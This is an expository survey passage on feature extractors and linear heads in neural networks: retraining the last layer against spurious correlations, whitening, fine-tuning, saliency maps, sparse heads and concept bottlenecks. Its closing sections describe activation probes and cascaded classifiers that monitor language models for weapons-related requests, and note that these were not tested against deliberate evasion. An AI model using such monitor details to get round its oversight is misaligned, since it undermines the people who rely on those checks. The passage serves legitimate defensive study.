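### Birds on the wrong background

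In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) ran this test on Waterbirds, a benchmark made by pasting photographs of birds onto photographs of land or water. The task is to tell landbirds from waterbirds. In 95% of the training images the background matches the bird. The training set has 3,498 landbirds on land, 1,057 waterbirds on water, 184 landbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land. Researchers usually report worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among these four groups.

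After ordinary training on Waterbirds, a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet reached a worst-group accuracy of 73.8%. When Kirichenko and colleagues replaced the backgrounds of the test images with plain grey, the same network reached 93.7%, close to the 95.5% of a network trained only on birds against grey. A network trained without any images of birds on mismatched backgrounds reached 38.4% on the original test images and 94% on the grey ones. These networks had learned to recognise the birds, but the background often outweighed the bird in the final score. The score for a whole image was close to the sum of the scores for the bird alone and the background alone, so the two cues contributed almost independently.

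Kirichenko and colleagues replaced the network's head with a logistic regression fitted to held-out images, using equally many from each group. For Waterbirds, this meant fitting 2,048 features with about 500 images, so they added a penalty that sets many weights to zero. The penalty raised worst-group accuracy from 87.7% to 92.9%. They also averaged ten heads, each fitted to a different balanced subset.

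They repeated the experiment on three other benchmarks. In CelebA, the task is to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities, and only 1% of the training images show blond men. In MultiNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, follows from it or does neither, and words such as "never" are more common in the contradictions. In CivilComments, the task is to detect toxic comments, and the misleading cue is the mention of a group such as women or Muslims. The last column of the table shows results for Group DRO, which trains the entire network with extra weight on the worst group and needs a group label for every training example.

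| Benchmark | Worst group, old head | Worst group, new head | Average, old head | Average, new head | Worst group, Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% | 77.7% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% | 69.9% |

The new heads roughly matched Group DRO with a small fraction of the computation. Average accuracy fell because it weights each group by its share of the training data, where the misleading cue is usually right. An engineer who expects the same proportions in use would do better to keep the old head.

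The source of the core feature is less clear. A ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and never trained on Waterbirds reached 88.7% worst-group accuracy with a balanced head, so most of the useful bird features came from ImageNet. When Kirichenko and colleagues trained the extractor on Waterbirds from random weights, a new head raised worst-group accuracy only from 6.9% to 53.9%. The training set has 4,800 images, which may be too few to learn good features from. On the much larger CelebA, a new head on an extractor trained from scratch reached 85.0%, so that network did learn the core feature from skewed data.

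The new head should also be trained on data the extractor has not seen. Refitting the head on a balanced subset of the original training set gave 80.7% on CelebA and 58.0% on CivilComments, well below the figures for held-out data. In another variant, Kirichenko and colleagues kept the smallest groups out of the extractor's training and used them only for the head. This raised the results to 89.0% and 66.5%, even though the extractor had seen less varied data. Features probably look more reliable on examples the network has already trained on than on new ones.

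Replacing the head has a smaller effect when the misleading training data have also shaped the features. On images in which shape and texture conflict, such as a cat with an elephant's skin, an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 classified by shape only 21.4% of the time. A new head fitted to images without their original texture raised this to 34.0%. Training the entire network on those images raised it to 81.4%, though that network's accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs was 60.3%, compared with 76.0% for the original.

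Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, compared feature extractors by refitting the head on each one. They found that ordinary training produces features about as good as those from specialised methods such as Group DRO. If so, much of the benefit of those methods comes from a better head.

### Why the balance of the held-out data matters

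Balancing held-out data requires labels for the misleading cue as well as the class. LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023), in *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, reported that a new head could help even without cue labels, and that there was some improvement even when the held-out examples were a random sample of the training data. This was surprising because such a sample has the same imbalance as the data used to train the old head.

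Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, looked for the reason on the same four benchmarks. They first suspected neural collapse, in which the training features of each class shrink towards a single point. The largest group in a class would dominate that point, so the original head would fit that group at the expense of smaller ones. Held-out features would not collapse this way, so gradient descent could move the new head towards the boundary with the widest margin, the one farthest from its nearest example. Under some conditions, this boundary is also the best one for the worst group.

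The measurements didn't support this explanation. The usual measure of collapse did not approach zero on any benchmark, even after more than three times the normal amount of training. New heads were still far from the widest-margin boundary after ten times the normal number of steps. A group's margin also correlated only weakly with its accuracy, at about 0.28 on Waterbirds and between −0.14 and 0.06 on CivilComments.

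Hill and colleagues then varied the group ratio, which is the size of the minority groups divided by the size of the majority groups and is about 0.05 in the Waterbirds training set. They set this ratio between 0.05 and 1, separately for the training set and the held-out set, while keeping the amount of data constant. For a fair comparison, they also trained the ordinary network on the held-out examples. Retraining the head clearly helped only when the held-out set had the higher group ratio, and it did harm when the held-out set was less balanced than the training set.

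At a given ratio, a refitted head also had worst-group accuracy close to that of a whole network trained on data with that ratio. The two accuracies had a correlation above 0.9 on Waterbirds and CivilComments, but the correlation was lower on MultiNLI and uneven on CelebA. Exact balance isn't always best, since accuracy on MultiNLI fell as the groups approached equal size. Hill and colleagues attribute this drop to an optimal mixture that over-represents the majority groups.

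The earlier gains without group labels now have a simpler explanation. On Waterbirds, LaBonte and colleagues took their held-out images from the benchmark's validation set, which is more balanced than its training set. On CelebA and CivilComments, they trained the original networks with a form of class balancing that lowers worst-group accuracy over time, which left more room for a new head to improve it.

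An engineer can also improve the balance without knowing the groups. Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues (2023), in *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting*, give more weight to held-out examples that the original network gets wrong. Each weight is proportional to e^(−γp), where p is the probability the network gave the correct class and γ sets the strength of the effect. With γ = 4, an example with p = 0.2 counts about 16 times as much as one from the same class with p = 0.9. A network that relies on background fails mostly on birds with mismatched backgrounds, so this rule increases the influence of the small groups. It does the same for mislabelled images, which the network also gets wrong.

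Fitting a new head can also make a classifier rely on a misleading cue. In *SpurAudio*, Abu Ayoub, Tukan and Mualem (2026) mixed sounds such as coughing with unrelated background sounds 8 decibels quieter. They gave each classifier one or five labelled clips per class and tested it on clips with either the same pairings of sound and background or altered ones. Many methods were much less accurate when the pairings changed, including methods that fit a new head to a large, frozen, pretrained audio model. Methods that scored similarly on the standard test differed widely in how much accuracy they lost. In so few labelled clips, the background paired with a class predicts the label as well as the sound itself does, so a good extractor offers little protection.

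### Dividing the blame between extractor and head

Last-layer retraining shows that some of the error is due to the head. To measure how much, Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, trained some networks on clean data, where the misleading cue is unrelated to the label, and others on skewed data, where the cue nearly always matches the label. They then combined extractors trained on one kind of data with heads trained on the other, and tested every combination on clean data.

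Suppose the error rates are as follows. The numbers are invented.

| | Clean head | Skewed head |
|---|---|---|
| Clean extractor | 10% | 16% |
| Skewed extractor | 18% | 30% |

Skewed training raises the error from 10% to 30%. Replacing the skewed network's extractor with the clean one lowers the error to 16%. By this measure, the extractor is responsible for 14 of the 20 added points and the head for 6. Replacing the head instead lowers the error to 18%, which makes the head responsible for 12 points and the extractor for 8.

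Both calculations are correct. The skewed extractor alone adds 8 points to the clean network's error, the skewed head alone adds 6, and the remaining 6 appear only when the two are combined. The data don't determine how to divide these last 6 points between the parts. A statement such as "70% of the problem is in the features" is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies which part was replaced first.

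Tsoy and Konstantinov call the two measures of the extractor's share spurious feature encoding and core feature forgetting. Spurious feature encoding is how much worse a head trained on skewed data performs with the skewed extractor than with the clean one, which is 14 points in the example. Core feature forgetting is the same gap for a head trained on clean data, which is 8 points.

The head for each combination has to learn under the same conditions as the original, or differences in training would distort the comparison. Tsoy and Konstantinov therefore trained the networks in parallel. At each step, they updated a clean network on a batch of clean images and a second network on skewed versions of the same images. The second network used the same extractor weights but had its own head, which adapted gradually as the extractor changed. In last-layer retraining, by contrast, the extractor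 is already finished.

The study tested VGG-11, ResNet-18, a small vision transformer called DeiT-Ti, and a modernised convolutional network called ConvNeXt-T on three datasets. The cue was a handwritten digit blended into the corner of each photograph in CIFAR-10, the background in Waterbirds, and the person's gender in CelebA. In the main experiments, all four networks started from ImageNet weights. In the stronger setting, the cue matched the label in 127 of every 128 training images.

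In that setting, skewed training raised the error of ResNet-18 on Waterbirds from 2.1% to 18.2%. The extractor accounts for nearly all of this rise when measured by spurious feature encoding, but only a third when measured by core feature forgetting. Across all 12 combinations of dataset and architecture, the extractor's share was 82% to 100% by the encoding measure and 12% to 33% by the forgetting measure. A skewed head on a clean extractor therefore added little error, and a clean head on a skewed extractor removed between two thirds and seven eighths of the added error. This agrees with Kirichenko and colleagues' finding that the core feature mostly survives, but it also shows that some of it is lost.

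Tsoy and Konstantinov also divided each network into six blocks, the last being the head, to find where the damage arose. Earlier layers generally contributed more to encoding the misleading cue, and deeper layers more to forgetting the core feature. For DeiT-Ti on the watermarked photographs, two early blocks accounted for 80% of the encoding. But where the encoding occurred depended on the cue. In CelebA, about 60% of it came from the last block before the head in all four architectures, perhaps because gender is a more abstract property than a digit in the corner.

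The rise in error can't be divided neatly among single layers either. On the watermarked photographs, keeping any one skewed block of DeiT-Ti before the head and training the rest on clean data caused at most 1% of the rise, while keeping all five caused about 20%. The clean blocks presumably compensated for one skewed block but couldn't when all the earlier layers were skewed.

### When the core feature is never learned

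Refitting the head cannot help if the extractor ignored the core feature. An extractor might do so because of simplicity bias, the tendency of neural networks to learn the simplest feature that predicts the label and neglect more complicated ones. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) demonstrated an extreme form of this bias in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*. They built inputs from several features, each enough to predict the label perfectly. They counted a feature as simpler if a piecewise linear classifier needs fewer straight pieces to use it. One dataset combined a feature in which a single threshold separates the classes with several in which the classes alternate across five bands.

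They then shuffled features among the test inputs to see which ones the trained networks used. Shuffling the simplest feature reduced the networks to guessing, while shuffling all the complicated features at once left their ranking of the inputs perfect. This held for fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks, and adding more complicated features did not change it. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) later formally defined the bias and established it for networks with one hidden layer.

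Shuffling tests what the network's answers depend on, but its extractor may encode more than that. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore repeated part of the experiment with a refitted head. Each image had a handwritten 0 or 1 in its top half and an example from a harder pair of classes in its bottom half: the digits 7 and 9, coats and dresses, or cars and trucks. The label always matched the bottom half. When the top half also always matched the label in training, the networks followed it even on test images where it was wrong, and scored 0% in the worst group.

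For the digits 7 and 9, a new head on these networks' features reached 99% accuracy in the worst group. However, an extractor that has learned only to tell 0 from 1 may produce features that also help tell 7 from 9. As a control, Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network on the top halves alone and fitted a head for the bottom halves, which gave 92.5%. The full network's higher accuracy shows that it had learned something about 7 and 9. For the other two datasets, the full network did no better than the control, which scored 92.1% on clothing and 61.4% on vehicles, so the experiment gives no evidence that training on the full images taught the network the core feature. For vehicles, the features were also of little use.

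A small number of exceptions in the training data made a large difference. When 95% or 99% of the top halves matched the label, refitted heads did almost as well as networks trained on the bottom halves alone, even for cars and trucks. Another experiment used handwritten digits in five classes, each with its own colour, and varied how many training digits had the colour of their class. A network trained on digits with no link between colour and class scored 94.5% in the worst group.

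| Training digits with the colour of their class | Worst group, old head | Worst group, new head |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 85.1% | 93.8% |
| 90% | 66.0% | 92.6% |
| 95% | 40.8% | 91.6% |
| 99.5% | 0.0% | 80.4% |
| 100% | 0.0% | 77.3% |

As the spurious correlation in the training data strengthens, the original head fails well before the features do. At 95% correlation, the network misclassifies most of the worst group, but a new head loses only about three points compared with unbiased training. Near 100%, the features deteriorate as well. Hermann and Lampinen had also built datasets in which networks suppressed predictive features, so the outcome depends on how difficult the cues are relative to each other and how often they disagree. It remains open to dispute whether ordinary training preserves enough of the core feature on real data, as the title of Le and colleagues' *Is Last Layer Re-Training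 Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) indicates.

### Rescaling the features before fitting a head

A linear head can have a simplicity bias of its own, even when the extractor has kept everything. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters et al., 2026) traces this bias to the size of the features. Engineers usually fit a head with a penalty on the sum of its squared weights. Suppose colour varies with a standard deviation of 5 and shape with a standard deviation of 1. For a change of one standard deviation in colour to move the score by 1, the head needs a weight of 0.2, which adds 0.04 to the sum. The same effect from shape needs a weight of 1, which adds 1. The penalty for using shape is therefore 25 times as large, so the head favours colour. A head trained by gradient descent without a penalty shows a similar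 bias if a linear boundary can separate the training classes.

Whitening removes this advantage by transforming the features so that they are uncorrelated and all have the same variance. Because the transformation is linear and invertible (except along directions in which the training features do not vary), it changes only which linear head training selects. The method needs no group labels and no knowledge of the misleading cue.

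Holstege and colleagues analysed a simulated task with a core feature, a larger-scale misleading feature that matched the label in 90% of the training examples, and many features of pure noise. An ordinary head relied on the misleading feature and used the noise features to fit the examples where it didn't match the label. For whitened features, they derived a formula for the weights that the head approaches as the numbers of examples and noise features grow. With their simulation's settings, the formula gives a weight of about 0.97 on the core feature and, after adjusting for scale, 0.02 on the misleading one.

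On Waterbirds, whitening raised worst-group accuracy by 13.5 points over a head fitted to the raw features and by 23.6 points over standardisation, which gives each feature the same variance but leaves them correlated. Whitening also helped on CelebA but had no significant effect on MultiNLI. Combining it with the balanced refitting of Kirichenko and colleagues brought a further gain on Waterbirds and no significant change on the other two datasets.

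The method assumes that the misleading cue is among the features with high variance. If the core feature varies most, whitening removes an advantage that would have helped the head. Holstege and colleagues suspect a similar problem on MultiNLI, where negation words are a misleading cue but may also be needed to judge some sentences correctly. Whitening can also magnify noise when there are nearly as many features as examples, because some directions then have almost no measured variance and whitening scales them up. Holstege and colleagues reduce this problem by adjusting the estimated variances before rescaling.

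### Why fine-tuning can spoil good features

When the extractor lacks a feature, the engineer has to change the extractor, usually by fine-tuning. Kumar and colleagues found that fine-tuning can lower accuracy on shifted data, and they traced the drop to the standard practice of starting with an untrained head.

A network with three weights shows the mechanism. Its extractor computes z = b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ from the input (x₁, x₂), and its head outputs vz. The correct answer is x₁ + x₂, and pretraining has found perfect features, b₁ = b₂ = 1. If every training input is (1, 0), with the answer 1, a head trained on the frozen features learns v = 1. The network is then right for every input, including (0, 1), which was not in the training data.

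Fine-tuning from v = 0 gives a different result. The gradient for b₂ is proportional to x₂, which is 0 in all the training data, so b₂ stays at 1. The gradient for b₁ is proportional to v, and the gradient for v is proportional to b₁ with the same factor, so v² − b₁² keeps its starting value of −1 if the steps are very small. Training stops when the output for (1, 0) is correct, at vb₁ = 1. Together these two equations give b₁ ≈ 1.27 and v ≈ 0.79. The network then fits its training data perfectly but outputs 0.79 for (0, 1).

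If v happens to start at 3, the same calculation gives b₁ ≈ 0.35 and v ≈ 2.85, so the output for (0, 1) is 2.85 instead of 1. The extractor has compensated for the head's error, but only on inputs like those in the training data. If v starts at 1, the training error and all the gradients are zero, so nothing changes.

Kumar and colleagues proved a general version for linear extractors with several features. If the pretrained features are perfect and the head starts at random, then, except for some special alignments, fine-tuning has a positive error on shifted data throughout training, so stopping early can't remove it. In their experiments, fine-tuning averaged 61.3% accuracy on the shifted test data even when the stopping point was chosen using that data, compared with 67.1% for frozen features.

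Their remedy is to train the head first, with the extractor frozen, and then fine-tune the whole network. The table gives accuracies on six familiar datasets and ten shifted ones, then on two of the shifted datasets individually. In DomainNet, a network trained on sketches has to recognise photographs, paintings and clip art. CIFAR-10.1 is a new collection of photographs made to resemble CIFAR-10 closely.

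| Method | Familiar data, average | Shifted data, average | DomainNet, shifted | CIFAR-10.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% | 55.5% | 92.3% |
| Frozen features, new head | 82.9% | 66.2% | 79.7% | 82.7% |
| Head first, then fine-tuning | 85.7% | 68.9% | 80.7% | 93.5% |

Training the head first combined most of the advantages of the other two methods, and it needs about as much computation as ordinary fine-tuning. On animal photographs, it changed the features of familiar images about 17 times less than ordinary fine-tuning did, as the theory predicts. The exception was familiar satellite images, where its accuracy was 51.8%, compared with 56.5% for ordinary fine-tuning. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the pretrained features were poor for that task, so larger changes to the extractor helped. Their proof for the method covers only perfect pretrained features, which need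 no fine-tuning, so the evidence for its benefit is experimental.

Later work suggests that choosing which layers to retrain is less simple than "head first". Kirichenko and colleagues retrained different amounts of the network from scratch on the small balanced set for Waterbirds. Worst-group accuracy was 93.1% when they retrained the last layer, 90.7% for the last block, and 35.6% for the whole network. Fine-tuning the whole network from its ImageNet weights on the same set gave 89.3%, still worse than retraining only the head. With only a few hundred examples, an engineer can estimate a head much more reliably than millions of extractor weights.

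Lee, Chen and colleagues found that the best group of layers to retrain depends on the type of shift. Tsoy and Konstantinov tested a related idea for misleading cues by raising or lowering the learning rate of individual blocks, or by training the head and then the whole network briefly before freezing all but one block. Their measures of where encoding and forgetting occurred, together with the position of the block, explained between 32% and 54% of the variation in how well these changes worked. Adjusting the weight penalty on individual blocks had no predictable effect. They concluded that such remedies have to be chosen separately for each dataset and architecture, which in practice requires some held-out examples where the cue and the label disagree.

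## Using the split to explain and monitor models

Many tools use the split without changing the classifier, either to explain its predictions or to attach a second head that detects something else. An explanation is right only if the features mean what the analyst thinks and the head depends on them. A monitor needs less, since it works if z contains the information in a readable form and continues to do so on the inputs the monitor will receive.

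### Where in an image the score comes from

Class activation maps, which Zhou and colleagues introduced in 2015, are heatmaps of how much each part of an image adds to a class score. They rely on a common design for convolutional networks. The last convolutional layer produces a grid of values for each feature, the network averages each grid into one number of z, and a linear head computes the scores. Making a map takes four steps:

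1. Run the image through the network and keep the grids. Write A_k(i, j) for the value of feature k at position (i, j).
2. Look up the head's weight w_k for each feature in the row of the chosen class.
3. At each position, add up w_k × A_k(i, j) over all the features.
4. Enlarge the resulting grid to the size of the image and lay it over the picture.

The head averages first and then multiplies by the weights, while the map multiplies first. The order doesn't affect the result, so the logit of the class is exactly the average of the map plus the constant b.

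In a two by two grid, feature 1 responds to a triangle's corners and has the value 4 at the top left, where the triangle is. Feature 2 responds to red and has the value 4 at the bottom right, where there is a red patch. All other values are 0, so averaging each feature over the grid gives z = (1, 1). The misled head from the previous section, shape + 3 × colour, has the weights (1, 3) for triangles. The map is 4 at the top left and 12 at the bottom right, and its average is 4, which equals the logit, 1×1 + 3×1. The heatmap is brightest on the red patch, so the engineer can see that colour contributes more than shape.

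A change of basis alters the head's weights but not this map, because the features at every position change to compensate. Adding the same row to every class's weights does change the map, even though it leaves all the probabilities unchanged. For example, subtracting (0, 3) from the triangle row (1, 3) and the circle row (−1, −3) gives (1, 0) and (−1, −6), and the red patch disappears from the triangle map. A map of the difference between the two classes' scores avoids the problem, because the difference between the rows is (2, 6) in both versions.

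The picture also looks more precise than the method is. A ResNet-50 reduces a 224-by-224-pixel image to a 7-by-7 grid, and each value in that grid depends on a region of the image much larger than its own square.

Grad-CAM extends class activation maps to networks other than those that end in averaging and a linear head. It replaces w_k with the gradient of the class score with respect to feature k's grid, averaged over the grid, and sets negative totals to zero. For networks that end in averaging and a linear head, these gradients are proportional to the weights, so the two maps differ only in scale and in the removed negative values. If several non-linear layers lie above the cut, a gradient describes only the effect of small changes, and the map no longer adds up to the score.

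### Heads with few weights

A heatmap shows where the evidence lies but not which features matter. An engineer could read those from the head, except that ResNet-50 has 2,048 weights for every class. Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, kept the extractor and fitted a new head with most weights at zero. They rescaled every feature to mean 0 and variance 1 and added a penalty to the training loss:

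λ × [(1 − α)/2 × (sum of squared weights) + α × (sum of absolute weights)].

The absolute-value part of the penalty produces the zeros. Its slope stays the same however small a weight becomes, so a feature keeps a non-zero weight only if it reduces the loss faster than the penalty grows. Wong and colleagues fitted a series of heads with different values of λ and chose the sparsest one whose validation accuracy was within 5% of the best. For ImageNet this left 20 to 30 features per class.

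They also tested each head with only its largest weights per class, ten for images and five for text:

| Task | Original head | Sparse head | Original head, largest weights only | Sparse head, largest weights only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet objects | 74.0% | 72.2% | 58.5% | 69.8% |
| Ten kinds of place | 83.3% | 77.4% | 83.6% | 77.4% |
| Sentiment of film reviews | 91.5% | 90.4% | 53.1% | 90.4% |
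| Toxic comments | 83.3% | 82.5% | 55.4% | 82.3% |

On the film reviews, the original head's accuracy was close to chance with only its five largest weights, but 91.3% without them. A list of the "most important features" of an ordinary head can therefore be almost useless for explaining its predictions.

To test whether people understood the sparse heads better, Wong and colleagues showed crowd workers pictures of five features that a head used for one class, along with the features' weights. The workers didn't know the class and had to choose which of three images the model would rate most likely to belong to it. They chose correctly 63.0% of the time for the sparse head and 35.6% for the original one, compared with 33.3% for guessing.

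The sparse heads also exposed a flaw in a toxicity classifier that its developers had retrained to stop treating the names of religions and other groups as signs of abuse. The retrained classifier instead treated these names as evidence against toxicity. Adding the word "christianity" to comments that the sparse-headed model had correctly called toxic changed the answer to non-toxic 74.4% of the time.

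This explanation describes the new classifier and applies to the original only as far as the two agree. On the same comments, the original head also gave the wrong answer 62.2% of the time, so here the explanation mostly carried over. The method also depends on the basis in which the network stores its features. A head that is sparse in one basis may be dense in another, as in the earlier example, where changing the basis turned the weights (1, 0) into (1, −1).

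### Forcing the features to have names

A designer can fix the meaning of the features in advance instead of working it out afterwards. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) gave one layer one unit per named concept and trained each unit to match human labels for that concept. The head received only these units. For knee X-rays, the ten concepts included bone spurs and a narrowed joint space, and the head predicted the severity of arthritis on a scale from 0 to 3. For photographs of 200 bird species, the 112 concepts were attributes such as wing colour.

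"Concept Bottleneck Models" compares three ways to train the extractor and the head. Independent training gives the head the true concept labels as input. Sequential training fits the extractor first, then fits the head using the extractor's predicted concepts as input. Joint training fits both parts together on a weighted sum of the concept loss and the task loss.

| Model | Error in X-ray severity | Bird species error | Bird species error, changed backgrounds |
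|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% | 62.7% |
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% | 48.2% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% | 49.6% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% | 48.2% |

The X-ray column gives the root mean squared error. For the last column, Koh and colleagues trained new models on birds pasted onto a different kind of background for each species, then changed the pairings in the test. The concept models lost less accuracy, probably because many species with different backgrounds share a concept such as black wings, so the concept is less strongly linked to any one background.

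The main benefit is that a user can correct a predicted concept and let the head recompute its answer. Replacing two predicted concepts with a radiologist's values lowered the X-ray error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. But in a joint model with very little weight on the concept loss, replacing concepts slightly raised the error, because its units no longer matched the concepts they were named after. The results for birds are optimistic, since Koh and colleagues gave every bird of a species the same attributes and simulated an expert who never makes mistakes.

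Linear probes fitted to an ordinary network for the same concepts got 9.3% of the bird attributes wrong, while the bottleneck models got 3.1% to 3.4% wrong. If an engineer knows in advance which concepts matter, training the network to predict them works better than probing for them afterward.

### What a concept score carries besides its concept

A unit can match its concept perfectly and still carry other information. Suppose the only concept is "triangle", and the extractor outputs 0.99 for red triangles and 0.97 for blue ones. Both scores indicate a triangle, but a head can separate them with a threshold at 0.98 and so use the colour. Researchers call this leakage.

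Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, used handwritten digits to show that concept scores can contain more information than the concepts' true values. They trained an extractor on images with no fours or fives to predict two concepts, "is a four" and "is a five". Both are false for every image, so their true values give no information about whether a digit is odd or even. A second network nevertheless predicted odd or even from the two scores with 69% accuracy, against 50% expected from guessing. The extractor's training had finished before the odd-or-even task was introduced, so that task couldn't have caused the extractor to add information to the scores. Mahinpei and colleagues explain that a concept's probability depends on how far the image lies from that concept's boundary, and this distance reveals where the image lies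 relative to other images.

Joint training makes the problem worse when the list of concepts is incomplete. In another test, the label was whether at least two of three independent concepts were true, and the model had units for only two of them. A classifier given the true values of those two concepts can reach an AUC (the probability of ranking a random positive example above a random negative one) of at most 0.875. The model reached 0.999, so its two units must also have carried information about the third concept. The head's weights on those units therefore don't measure the importance of the two named concepts alone.

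*Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) attributes leakage to soft labels, meaning scores between 0 and 1. One remedy is to round each score to yes or no before it reaches the head, as *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes for "hard" concept bottlenecks. Rounding removes the colour in the triangle example, but it isn't a complete solution. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts captured more about the digits than they expected. They also tried adding unlabelled units to hold whatever the named concepts miss, but the units didn't reliably take up the missing concept. Making the units uncorrelated failed too, since uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other. They recommend minimising the mutual information between units and having experts revise the list of concepts.

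Measures of leakage also need care, because a model can have a low score without using its concepts to predict the label. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) scores leakage as the information that a predicted concept gives about the label minus the information that the concept's true value gives, averaged over all concepts. An ordinary concept bottleneck scored 0.052, and a variant that represents each concept by a whole vector scored 0.098. A third design scored only 0.002, because it predicts the label from the image and not from its concepts.

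*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that eliminating leakage is the wrong aim, because real lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete. On the bird task with only 22 concepts, a model without leakage reached 47.6% accuracy. A model with 500 additional unnamed units reached 73.3% and predicted the 22 concepts about as well. This second model was trained with an extra loss, the task error after replacing every predicted concept with its true value, which trains the head to respond when a user corrects a concept. Adding this loss also made several leaky designs respond to corrections, which they had hardly done before.

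For each class, the two heads also shared an average of 4.3 of the five units with the largest weights. Espinosa Zarlenga takes this as evidence that the heads use the concepts in similar ways. But 500 small weights can together outweigh five large ones, as happened in the original heads of Wong and colleagues. The gain of about 26 points must come from information that the concept names don't cover, so the 22 concepts explain only part of each decision. The more accurate model may still be the better choice for a user who needs accuracy and wants to be able to correct the model.

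### Information that is present but unused

When there are no named units, researchers look for a concept by fitting a probe. A successful probe does not prove that the model uses the concept, because the probe may have learned the task on its own, or the model may ignore the information the probe found.

Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks in 2019 to detect the first problem. In a test of whether a language model encodes parts of speech, for example, the control task gives each word a fixed random label, so "dog" might always have label 7. A probe can do well on this task only by memorising the words. Suppose one probe scores 95% on parts of speech and 90% on the random labels, while a simpler one scores 94% and 70%. The simpler probe's success is better evidence about the representation because that probe is much less able to memorise.

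Control tasks don't address the second problem. In extractor A, from the first section, a probe predicts the colour with 100% accuracy, yet the shape head gives colour a weight of 0. At the penultimate layer, an engineer can check this by multiplying W by the direction in which colour moves z. This check doesn't work at earlier layers because non-linear layers follow them, so the engineer has to change the activations and see whether the output changes. Koh and colleagues point out that a probe's weights don't show how to change one concept alone, because moving z along them may alter other features too.

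Zhang (2026), in *Encoded but Disconnected*, examined errors that three vision-language models made when asked whether an object appears in a picture. Zhang applied each model's own output layer to its middle layers and found that, in 68% to 91% of the errors, the correct answer was the top candidate at some middle layer. Zhang then used activation patching, which copies activations from one run of the model into another and lets the later layers finish. Copying a whole layer's activations corrected the answer in none of 50 pairs of questions for the first model, none of 44 for the second, and at most one of 50 at any single place for the third. Zhang concludes that the answer in the middle layers does not drive the output.

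The experiment is weaker evidence for this than it appears. The middle layers favoured "yes" in at least 95% of the cases where a model wrongly answered "no", but favoured "no" in fewer than 5% of the cases where it wrongly answered "yes". Middle layers that favour "yes" whatever the picture shows would produce the same pattern, so part of the "encoded answer" may be a bias towards "yes".

The patching test also has a problem, because Zhang copied activations only from questions with a different correct answer. For a yes-or-no question, that different answer is the wrong one the model had already given, so the copied activations would favour the same mistake even if the later layers used them. Extractor A establishes the distinction between presence and use without this study, but it remains uncertain how often large models contain a correct answer without using it.

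### Activation probes as monitors

A probe can work as a monitor even if the model doesn't use the information the probe detects. Companies that run language models want to detect requests for help with weapons or cyberattacks, but checking every conversation with a second language model takes a lot of compute. A probe adds very little because it uses activations that the main model already computes. An all-layer probe on a model with 27 billion parameters takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while running a separate model with 4 billion parameters takes about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

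In 2025, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues tested this at Anthropic in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*. Constitutional classifiers are filters trained on synthetic examples generated from written rules about permitted and forbidden content. The researchers trained their detectors on about 70,000 prompts, half of them seeking information on biological weapons, and compared the detectors with separate classifiers of several sizes. The computation figures are fractions of the main model's computation, and those for the probe and the retrained layer are illustrative because the true figures are confidential.

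| Detector | Extra computation | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, moving average over tokens | 0.1% | Between separate classifiers costing 2% and 9% |
| Last layer retrained, the rest shared | 4.25% | Similar to a separate classifier costing 25% |

Retraining the last 2, 4, 8 or 16 layers was not clearly better than retraining only the last one, so the shared layers already supplied what the detector needed. The detectors with shared layers also did better on new kinds of prompt than their loss on the training distribution suggested. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues attribute this to the larger model whose layers the detectors share. They didn't test the detectors against people trying to defeat them.

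A small probe can also select which inputs a larger classifier checks. The average compute per input is the probe's compute plus the larger classifier's compute times the share of inputs that the probe passes on. If the probe uses 0.1% of the main model's compute, the larger classifier is the same size as the main model, and the probe passes on 5% of inputs, the average is 0.1% + 0.05 × 100% = 5.1% of the main model's compute.

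Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, built such a system to check whole exchanges while the model is still writing. Training labels apply to the entire exchange, but a harmful exchange can begin harmlessly, so labelling every token "harmful" would train the probe to flag harmless openings. They therefore averaged the probe's logits over 16 tokens at a time and weighted the loss of each window by e to the power of its average logit. A window with a logit of 4 counts about 400 times as much as one with −2. The probe can thus give a harmless opening a low score with little penalty, but a confident false alarm anywhere adds heavily to the loss. When the probe's score passes a threshold, a separately trained language model examines the exchange, and the final score gives 55% of the weight to the probe and 45% to that model. The combination beat either part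 alone in their tests, partly because the two made different mistakes.

### Long and unfamiliar inputs

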